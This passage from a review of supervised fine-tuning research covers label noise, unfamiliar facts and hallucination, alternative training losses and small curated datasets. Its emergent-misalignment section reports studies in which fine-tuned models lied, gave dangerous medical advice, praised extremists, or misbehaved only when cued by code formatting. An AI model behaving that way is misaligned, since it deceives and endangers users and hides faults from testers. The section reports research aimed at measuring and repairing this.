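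The differences between tasks partly fit the earlier argument about scattered and shared errors. All the models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. A review has only one possible wrong label, so flipping 40% of the labels leaves the right one ahead by only 0.6 to 0.4, and a model that fits the data slightly badly can rank the wrong one first. In translation, each wrong reference is a different sentence, so none of them gains much probability, and the two larger models lost only about two points. The question-answering results fit the argument less well, because Qwen2 lost 18 points even though the wrong answers were also random. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that a randomly substituted answer will rarely appear in the passage, so the bad examples all trained the model to answer without relying on the passage.

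In *RobustFT*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested higher error rates on newer models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets with 30%, 50% or 70% noisy responses. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the model scored 65.3% before this training and 59.5%, 47.5% and 37.3%, respectively, after it. On biomedical questions with three possible answers, its score fell from 72.0% to 66.4%, 36.7% and 32.8%, the last of which is no better than guessing.

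These figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they don't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of fine-tuning. But when Luo and colleagues used their own method to find and relabel suspect responses before training, the model scored about 68% on MMLU at all three noise levels, so training on these questions wasn't harmful in itself.

The effect also depended on how good the model was to begin with. With 30% noise, Llama 3.2 3B still improved on four of the five datasets, though only by 0.1 points on MMLU. Its score on classifying the sentiment of financial news rose from 39.9% to 56.2%. The two larger models improved only on that dataset and got worse on the other four. With 70% noise, every model was worse than before on every dataset.

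This may be another reason *Self-Instruct* worked despite its many faulty responses. GPT-3 started from a very low score, so it could improve a lot just by learning to answer at all. Flawed data can help a model that already answers well much less, while harming it just as much.

### True answers that the model did not know

Schulman argued that a correct response can teach a model to guess if the model doesn't already know the fact in it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using data in which every response was the accepted answer. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?"

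They first had to find out what the model knew. They put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of the dataset |
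|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, sampled answer sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

The sorting seems to have worked. Even after fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorised all the examples, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped.

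The test questions were about facts that weren't in the training set, so the model could only answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. A drop in accuracy therefore means that it was giving false answers, or hallucinating, where it could have given true ones. A linear formula described the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. The pattern also held for seven types of question absent from the training data, with smaller coefficients of 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U. Learning the location of an obscure place could therefore make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

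The effect was largest in the model trained only on Unknown examples, whose accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% at the end of training.

Removing the Unknown examples helped only when training continued well past the peak. If training stopped at the peak, removing them made almost no difference, because the model had hardly begun to learn them. Training on only the HighlyKnown facts, the ones the model knew best, gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for a MaybeKnown training set and 43.5% for the unfiltered mix. The MaybeKnown set gave better results than the HighlyKnown one mainly because the model trained on it did better on facts it half knew.

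Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy no longer fell with more training. But it answered only 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that answered everything, so it withheld some answers it could have given correctly.

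The study covers one model and very short answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated it on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. With 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts in the training set, accuracy on other well-known facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

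Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the cause by inventing places and assigning them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model learned both sets completely. With a million invented places, its score on real places fell by up to 39 points after it learned the realistic names, but by at most 4 points after it learned the codes. With 10,000 places, names that were partly code caused an intermediate drop, and the drop was larger when the model's internal representations of the new names were closer to those of real cities. They conclude that new facts overwrite similar old ones.

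This counts against Schulman's explanation for the loss of known facts, since training on either set of places taught the model equally to answer questions about things it had never heard of. It doesn't test his main claim, which is about what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, because Kaplan and colleagues measured only questions the model could answer before fine-tuning.

### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

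In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on flawed answers about one narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which GPT-4o learned to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. When people asked it about other things, it sometimes lied, gave dangerous medical advice or praised extremists.

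In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They generated 6,000 questions for each subject and had GPT-4o write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Training on wrong answers in any subject led to malicious or unethical responses, while training on correct answers led to none. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more of these responses than obviously wrong ones.

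Their explanation is that a base model learns to imitate the many kinds of characters in its pretraining text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Making one of these characters more likely lowers the loss efficiently because it raises the probability of thousands of bad answers at once, but the character also behaves badly on other subjects. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

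They also mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 to measure how much bad data causes misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only at 75% incorrect answers for code. The internal pattern was already stronger at 5%, when the models still passed every behavioural test.

A model that passes those tests may still give misaligned answers in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the share rose to 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code, and some misaligned answers appeared even at 5%. The model had apparently learned to behave badly in contexts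 that resembled the bad data. This may also be why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on standard tests with 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none with 90%. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the good and bad examples appeared in the same context.

Attempts to repair the damage show a similar difference. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce a model's misalignment to nearly zero on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 10,000 helpful conversations but could still bring out the bad behaviour with cues related to code.

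A small amount of bad data is enough to misalign a model if no good data is mixed in. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of those examples, about 300, had roughly the same effect, but training on 1% did not. In Wang and colleagues' health mixtures, by contrast, misalignment appeared with 1,500 bad examples among 4,500 good ones. The models and subjects differ, but the comparison suggests that the proportion of bad examples matters more than their number.

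Some examples also contributed more to the misalignment than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's contribution, then retrained the model without some of them. Removing a random 20% changed little. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The ranking from one model worked less well on others, so such a filter would have to be rebuilt for each model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards.

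In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o models on data that was between 10% and 90% correct, and measured their conduct and task performance separately. In finance, health and law, task performance rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. Conduct was noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and wrong code didn't affect it at all. The paper is inconsistent about how 10–25% wrong data affects task performance, reporting a dramatic loss in the abstract but an insignificant effect in the results section. Its specific thresholds are therefore less reliable than its broader finding that conduct and task performance respond differently to wrong data.

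### Training without instructions, or on a single task

Other experiments make SFT data look much less important. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) deleted the instructions. They trained models on only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by a response, so nothing in the training data connected a request with its answer. They tried this method, which they call response tuning, on four base models with the responses from Alpaca and two datasets that people wrote or selected.

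The models still followed instructions. Human raters found about 90% of the answers from the response-tuned Gemma 2 9B acceptable but rejected 94% of the base model's. When raters compared response-tuned and normally tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they rated them equal 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. The normal version won most of the rest, often because its format suited the request better. After An and colleagues added refusals to the training data that explained which safety rule applied, again without the requests, the models refused unsafe requests almost as often as normally tuned ones, though they needed more examples to reach that rate.

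Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found much the same when they trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses without the instructions. An LLM judge preferred this model to the normally tuned version 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. It preferred the base model to the normally tuned version only 2.4% of the time. They also checked whether the responses gave away the instructions by repeating them. Fewer than 10% did, and removing the repetition from the data did not change the result.

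Response tuning seems to work because a base model can already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to an instruction's real response and to a response written for another instruction. The base Llama-2 gave the real response a higher probability 80% of the time, and the tuned model did so 77% of the time. The base model lacks a tendency to produce an answer at all. Response tuning makes answers more likely, and the model then uses what it already knows to produce a relevant one.

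The next experiment kept the instructions but limited training to a single task. The table shows how often each model beat a normally tuned version of itself.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

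A model trained only on poems could still write a biography or a recipe, and it wrote in verse mainly when the request resembled its training data. Training only on chess did not generalize this way, perhaps because a list of moves is so unlike an answer to any other request.

Hewitt and colleagues got a win rate of 24.4% without further training by combining the base Llama-2 with three hand-written rules. The rules gradually made ending the response more likely, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. The base models' pretraining data may have included instruction data, which could explain these results, but OLMo gave similar results and its developers did not deliberately include any.

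Pairing instructions with responses matters little for learning the format, and the range of tasks matters more. Models tuned without the pairing had a win rate of 43%, while those tuned on a single task reached at most 30%, which is far above the base model but well short of normal tuning.

### Why the results differ

These studies measured different things, and a single training run can improve one measure while worsening another. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. An LLM judge's preference for the model's answers rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but by the end of training the model's accuracy on known facts had fallen 7.4 points from its peak.

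A model can still learn the format from bad data because nearly every example teaches it, including those with mistakes. This is also why so little data is enough to learn it, and it fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that SFT mainly teaches a model how to present what it already knows.

Facts lack this protection because few examples concern any one fact. The results on invented places suggest that learning a new fact can also damage a model's knowledge of similar facts. The judges in the response-tuning studies might not have noticed such losses, because they compared the general helpfulness of answers.

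The effect of training errors on a model's conduct appears to depend mostly on what the errors have in common. When a model is told to give bad advice, it produces thousands of answers that are all bad in a similar way, and a model trained on them can lower its loss on every one by imitating a careless or malicious character. Imitating one such character wouldn't do the same for unrelated mistakes. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people, which presumably contains many unrelated mistakes. They saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. This fits the explanation, but a proper test would compare unrelated errors with similar ones at the same rate on the same questions.

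There is less evidence on reasoning. An and colleagues tested their models on school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.7% before tuning, 51.0% after normal tuning and 43.6% after response tuning, so removing the instructions lowered the score by 7 points, a drop that the comparisons of helpfulness did not reveal. For Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of tuning differed by only 1.4 points. These results don't measure the effect of wrong steps in the worked solutions.

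### Artificial and real errors

Most of these experiments used artificial errors, and real ones can have different effects. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, tolerated artificial label errors but did substantially worse with realistic ones that depended on the example. Flipping labels at random makes easy and hard examples equally likely to be wrong, whereas people make more mistakes on the hard ones, where correct labels would help the model most.

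Errors in real data also depend on who labeled it. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which 4,048 crowd workers had marked Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not. The workers' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. Guessing would give about 50%, so 9% suggests the worker had misunderstood the task or reversed the labels. Such a worker repeats the same mistake across comments, which makes it a shared error.

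Artificial data can exaggerate the danger as well. Few developers would knowingly train on a set in which a quarter of the health advice is harmful. Kaplan and colleagues designed their main experiment so that half of the facts were unknown to the model, and its score on known facts fell by about 15 points. With ordinary Alpaca data, the drop was about half as large when measured from the peak, and the model ended less than 3 points below where it started.

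## Experiments that change the loss and keep the data

If a model copies the faults in its training data because the loss rewards copying everything, training on the same data with a more selective loss should harm the model less. Researchers have tested this by training the same base model on the same examples with different losses.

### A family of losses

Li and colleagues study losses of the form

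f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

where p is the probability that the model gives to the reference token and α is a number that the developer chooses. When α is close to zero, p^α is approximately 1 + α log p, so the loss approaches −log p, the standard one. At α = 1 the loss is 1 − p. Researchers call this the −p loss, since the constant has no effect on training.

The standard loss raises the reference token's logit with a strength of 1 − p. For the whole family, the strength is p^α(1 − p):

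| Probability of the reference token | α → 0 (standard) | α = 1 (−p) | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

A token with probability 0.01 pulls about ten times as hard as a token with probability 0.9 under the standard loss, but about a ninth as hard under −p. Switching to −p removes 99% of the unlikely token's pull and a tenth of the likely token's. In the Tanzania example, the pull of "Dodoma" falls from 0.95 to 0.0475, about half that of the full stop.

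Changing α also changes which model fits the data best. Suppose a share q_i of the training responses give answer i. For α between 0 and 1, the average loss is smallest when the model's probabilities are proportional to q_i^(1/(1−α)), which is the data's distribution at a temperature of 1 − α. If eight people answer A and two answer B, the best-fitting model gives A a probability of 0.8 under the standard loss, 0.94 at α = 0.5 and 1 under −p.

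Minimizing −p fully would therefore train the model to always choose the most common token, as greedy decoding does after standard training. If most examples share an error, both methods reproduce it, but with −p, sampling can no longer produce the less common correct token. In practice, training stops long before this point, and tokens with very small gradients hardly change in probability, so the result depends heavily on the base model's initial probabilities.

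### From mathematics to unfamiliar puzzles

Li and colleagues first tested the losses on mathematics, which their base models had seen a lot of in pretraining. They trained four models for one pass over 67,000 worked solutions from a collection called NuminaMath. They also tried a simpler change, which kept the standard loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

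| Base model | Before SFT | Standard loss | −p | Standard, ignoring tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 | 10.33 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 | 18.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 | 32.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 | 38.16 |

For the two Qwen models, standard SFT was barely better overall than no SFT. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, the larger model scored 6.0 without SFT, 2.7 after standard SFT, and 8.8 after SFT with the −p loss.

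Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by the probability that the smaller Qwen model gave them before training. Most of the standard loss's shortfall came from the least likely 10%. Training on only the most likely 10% gave better results than standard SFT on all the tokens.

That last result is odd if SFT is supposed to teach mathematics, because a model has little to learn from tokens it already predicts almost perfectly. Much of the gain probably comes from raising the probability of answers the model could already produce. The scoring may have exaggerated this benefit. Li and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers at a temperature of 1, which penalises a model with flatter probabilities, but they used a temperature of 0 for the other two subjects in their main comparison. Greedy decoding might have given the standard model part of the improvement without changing the loss.

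In medicine, which the base models knew less well, the two losses gave similar results. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 47.2 with the standard loss and 45.9 with −p, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 33.6 and 33.8. But this similarity may not be very stable. Xie and colleagues trained on the same medical data and found that the standard loss scored almost 9 points higher than −p on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 points lower on Llama 3.2 3B.

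The order reversed on the puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard characters, which were absent from the pretraining data. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of them after training with the standard loss and none after training with −p, which made its answers less similar to the correct ones than the base model's. The other three models solved at most 1.3% with the standard loss and none with −p. Training with −p failed because nearly every token in these puzzles is so unlikely that its gradient under −p is only a small fraction of its gradient under the standard loss.

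Li and colleagues found a milder version of the same reversal with seven languages that are rare in pretraining data, including Swahili and Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 16.1 on a multilingual exam after standard SFT and 11.5 after training with −p.

Li and colleagues also compared the losses on ordinary instruction tuning, using about 140,000 general examples and an LLM judge. After a correction for length, the judge preferred the −p model's answers 41.0% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 49.6% for the 7-billion model and 57.5% for the 14-billion model. They attribute this trend to the larger models' greater knowledge. But they also trained the 3-billion model with a learning rate 25 to 50 times higher than the others', so size was not the only difference.

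These results show a limit of losses based only on p. An unlikely token is often noise if the model already knows the subject, but it is often what the model needs to learn if the subject is new. Li and colleagues suggest measuring the average probability of the training tokens first and choosing the loss accordingly. This can work for a dataset on one subject. It is harder for a general instruction dataset, which may contain both arithmetic the model knows well and facts it has never seen, because the same value of α has to be used for both.

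Learning less from unlikely tokens may have one advantage. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model gives more false answers as it learns facts it didn't already know. The −p loss should slow that learning and might protect the model's existing knowledge, but none of these studies tested it on Gekhman and colleagues' data.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

*On the Generalization of SFT* arrived at the −p loss in a different way. Its method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by p to cancel the 1/p factor in the reinforcement learning (RL) form of the SFT update. Because p · ∇(−log p) = −∇p, the gradient is the same as for −p. The 36.51 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the failure on puzzles are therefore, in effect, results for Dynamic Fine-Tuning too.

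In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem by choosing α separately for each token. Their method, DEFT, sets α to the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. This sum is close to 1 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and close to 0 when it spreads its probability over many.

Suppose the reference token has a probability of 0.01. If the model gives 100 tokens the same probability, α is 0.01 and the reference token pulls with a strength of about 0.95, almost as in standard SFT. If the model gives 0.99 to another token, α is about 0.98 and the strength drops to about 0.011. Under DEFT, an unlikely reference token therefore affects training strongly when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and only slightly when most of the probability is on another token.

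On the mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.55 with DEFT, 35.84 with −p and 23.46 with the standard loss. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.0% with DEFT. Wang and colleagues report only 0.8% for the standard loss, but Li and colleagues got 35.2% with the same model and type of puzzle, so DEFT's true advantage on the puzzles is probably much smaller than 42 points.

DEFT can't correct a confident mistake. If the base model assigns a probability near 1 to Dar es Salaam being the capital of Tanzania, a training example with the right answer hardly changes its prediction.

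Xie and colleagues bring in a second model for such cases. They describe each loss by the probabilities that it trains the model towards:

Q = γ · (all probability on the reference token) + (1 − γ) · (some other distribution)

In standard SFT, γ is 1. The −p loss corresponds to γ = p, with the remaining 1 − p weight on the model's own current predictions. A model can't learn from its own predictions, so the training signal disappears as p approaches zero. Xie and colleagues keep γ = p but replace the model's predictions with a blend of its predictions and a teacher's. If the teacher also predicts "Dodoma", the model learns it from the teacher even though the reference token has almost no weight.

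This method had the best average in all ten combinations of model and dataset tested. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on NuminaMath, it scored 39.49, against 37.33 for −p and 23.88 for the standard loss. But the teacher was usually the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Someone had already collected good data to train that version, and the new loss passes on some of the benefit of that data.

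### Choosing tokens and weighting examples

In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) keep the standard loss but extend the mask, which normally covers only the instruction, to part of the response. They fine-tune the base model on 10,000 examples to make a reference model, then measure how much the loss on each token in the remaining examples falls between the two models. A large fall suggests that the model can learn something from the token. The loss barely falls on a stock phrase, where it was already low, or on a random error, which the other examples don't help to predict. They keep the 60% of tokens with the largest falls. In the version that worked best for two of their three models, they clean the data in batches and use the model trained on each batch to score the next.

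Computing the loss on only selected tokens raised Llama 3.2 3B's average on seven benchmarks from 49.87 to 53.00. Using a random 60% of the tokens gave 49.43, so the choice of tokens mattered. A filter had already cut the data from 300,000 examples to 50,000, which suggests that even highly rated examples contain many tokens of little use. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by almost 8 points, but the score on the MMLU exam fell slightly.

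Pang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error after training:

error ≤ η + √(2 log(4/δ) / M)

Here η is the share of tokens with the wrong mask, M is the number of tokens, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. With 10 million tokens and δ = 0.05, the second term is only about 0.001, and discarding 40% of the tokens raises it to about 0.0012. By this bound, discarding a lot of text is worthwhile even for a small improvement in quality. But the bound assumes that tokens are independent, and tokens within a response are dependent, so it understates the risk of discarding text.

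Some developers instead compute the loss on the instruction as well as the response. This would not reduce the need for good data and would probably increase it. The typing errors in the earlier noise experiments did little harm, apparently because the loss excluded the input. Including the input in the loss would train the model to reproduce those errors.

Other methods leave the tokens alone and weight whole examples. In PoFT, from Fan, Hong and colleagues, in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the weight depends on how likely other instruction-tuned models find the response. It multiplies the standard gradient by

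τ = P_ref / (P_ref + P_model)

where each P is a typical probability per token, averaged geometrically over the response. If the reference models average 0.6 and the model in training 0.4, the weight is 0.6. If the reference models average only 0.1, it is 0.2. A response that other chat models find implausible therefore counts for less, whether it is wrong or just unusual.

Fan and colleagues are among the few to compare a new loss directly with filters, which they did by training Mistral 7B on a dataset called OpenHermes. The overall scores on a set of six benchmarks were:

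| Data | Standard loss | PoFT |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 61.94 | 63.52 |
| Filtered with IFD | 64.71 | 64.95 |
| Filtered with Deita | 64.31 | 64.49 |
| Filtered with InsTag | 64.04 | 64.27 |

All three filters raised the standard model's score by more than PoFT did. On filtered data, PoFT added only about 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, since the standard model's score varied by more than that between passes over the data. One would expect this if the filters and PoFT's loss mostly deal with the same bad examples.

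REALM, the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues tested on crowd workers' labels, uses the identity of whoever wrote each answer, which most SFT datasets discard. It assumes that annotator i gives a considered answer with probability β_i and otherwise picks at random among K options. The probability of a label is then β_i p + (1 − β_i)/K, where p is the probability the model gives that label. Training estimates β_i along with the model's weights.

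Suppose there are two options and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability p of 0.05. The label has 47% of its usual effect on the model if β_i is 0.9, and about 1% if β_i is 0.1. A loss based on p alone can't adjust the label's effect to the annotator's record in this way.

In Ghiasvand and colleagues' tests with simulated annotators, REALM beat standard SFT by 5.0 points on average, but the models had at most 780 million parameters and the tasks had fixed answer choices. REALM treats annotator errors as random guesses, which is reasonable for a careless worker choosing between two labels but not for a badly written essay.

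### Training on the model's own responses

All of these methods still train on a fixed set of responses. RL is a larger change, because the model writes the responses and a reward replaces the reference text. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) is the best-known comparison of SFT and RL. One of its tasks was a card game in which the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but the test prompt gave them different values. SFT did well under the training rule but often failed under the new one, where RL that started from an SFT model did better.

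Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They wrote in the prompt that face cards counted as 5 but scored the answers as if face cards counted as 10. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 68% of the time, close to its 71% under the training rule, so it was ignoring the sentence that stated the rule. The loss makes this likely because that sentence was identical in every training example and so didn't help predict the answer.

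They then kept the standard loss and changed the data. In one version the value of the face cards varied between examples, in another the responses included worked reasoning, and a third combined the two. The table gives Llama's success rates.

| Training | Face cards = 10 (training rule) | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
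| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

Training on varied rules taught the model to read the rule, and including worked reasoning helped it with values that were not in its training data. With both changes to the data, SFT beat RL on everything except the five-card game. The original dataset's problem was a lack of variety. Its answers were all correct, so checking the examples one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

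This supports the view that data can account for much of what people credit to RL, but it doesn't show that SFT can succeed without RL, because the worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after Lin and colleagues had trained it with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 responses to each question and discarded the wrong ones, so the SFT data depended on both RL and a correctness check. The RL results were also weak on their other task, a box-pushing puzzle. Llama solved only 43% of puzzles of the type it was trained on after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on reasoning, so that comparison tests one RL run more than it tests RL in general.

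Another study of the card game suggests that some of the damage comes from training for too long. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, measured success under a new rule throughout SFT. Llama 3.2 11B peaked early at 17.5%, then fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT, even as it kept improving under the training rule. RL brought it back to 15.4%. Stopping SFT at the peak would have worked slightly better than continuing and then using RL, though finding the peak would have required test questions with new rules. Jin and colleagues also report that RL could not undo very severe overfitting. Their paper is an early draft that still contains notes between its authors, so the exact figures may change.

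RL removes the need for reference responses but requires a reliable reward. A short program can check a card-game formula, but the reward models and LLM judges that score open-ended answers make mistakes, and RL reinforces the responses they score too highly.

On-policy distillation trains a model on its own responses, using a teacher model's probabilities to measure how far each token departs from the teacher's predictions. Like DAgger, it trains the model in situations that its own mistakes create. It also penalises text to which the teacher assigns low probability, so the model gets some information about what not to write.

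On-policy distillation doesn't remove the teacher's errors. It minimises the reverse KL divergence, which, like the forward KL, is zero only when the student and the teacher agree exactly, so a perfect student makes the teacher's errors at the same rate. The two divergences lead to different students only when the student can't match the teacher. In that case, the reverse KL lets the student leave out some of the teacher's responses instead of covering them all.

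### How much of the dependence lies in the loss

To show that a new loss makes data quality matter less, researchers need to train with both losses on both better and worse data, since higher scores alone don't show this. Li and colleagues did this on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions of which Qwen2.5-14B could already answer 82%. With the original labels, accuracy reached 95.0% with the standard loss and 93.4% with −p. After they corrupted some of the labels, accuracy fell to 27.0% with the standard loss but only to 91.6% with −p.

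This result may overstate the role of the loss when it attributes nearly all of the dependence on data quality to it. The questions have four options, so 27% accuracy is close to guessing, and Li and colleagues describe the corruption as small without giving the share of wrong labels. In the earlier noise experiments, models usually kept much more of their accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong. The result also comes from a case that suits −p, where the model already gets most of the answers right and its existing predictions can outweigh a wrong label.

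Xie and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison on real data. They trained three models on two mathematics datasets, NuminaMath with 67,000 examples and OpenR1 with 15,000:

| Base model | NuminaMath, standard | NuminaMath, −p | OpenR1, standard | OpenR1, −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.99 | 24.20 | 18.31 | 31.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.72 | 32.94 | 19.71 | 39.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.88 | 37.33 | 40.55 | 32.20 |

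For the two small models, changing the loss helped much more than changing the dataset. For the largest model, switching to the smaller dataset with the standard loss helped more than −p did on NuminaMath, and using −p on the smaller dataset made the model worse. This fits poorly with the idea that −p suits models that know the subject well, since the model it hurt was the strongest of the three. Perhaps only this model was ready to learn from the unlikely tokens in OpenR1, but Xie and colleagues did not test that.

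The loss therefore accounts for a substantial part of the dependence on data quality when the base model already gives correct answers high probability, and its probabilities can then replace some of the filtering. They don't help when the base model gives correct answers low probability. The methods that do better there use information from other models, records of who wrote each answer, or a program that checks the result. For example, if the dataset gives Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania and the base model spreads its probability thinly over many cities, training with the standard loss teaches the model the mistake, and training with −p as the loss teaches it almost nothing. The model can learn the right answer only from a teacher model that gives it or a reward that checks for it.

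## What small, hand-picked datasets showed

Developers have mostly kept the standard loss and worked on the data. In early 2023 that usually meant generating more of it cheaply, as the Alpaca team did with its 52,000 examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples in *LIMA*, and people tended to prefer its answers to those of the same model tuned on Alpaca's data. Meta soon reported a similar choice for its Llama 2 chat models. Within a year, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) described a consensus in *Long Is More for Alignment* that instruction tuning requires high-quality data, but they also asked what such data are.

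A small dataset can beat a large one because its responses are more accurate, longer, more uniform in style or closer to the test. Comparing final scores doesn't show which of these differences caused the improvement.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied requests, all answered in the style of a helpful assistant. They drew on these sources:

| Source | Examples | Average response length (tokens) |
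|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, short fiction | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a research collection | 50 | 92 |

The team used automatic rules to choose many of these examples. From Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, they took highly rated questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. A filter then removed answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers written in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. The team picked the Reddit stories by hand, because the most popular replies there tend to be jokes. In the 200 responses they wrote themselves, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. In 13 of these, they refused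 all or part of a harmful request and explained why.

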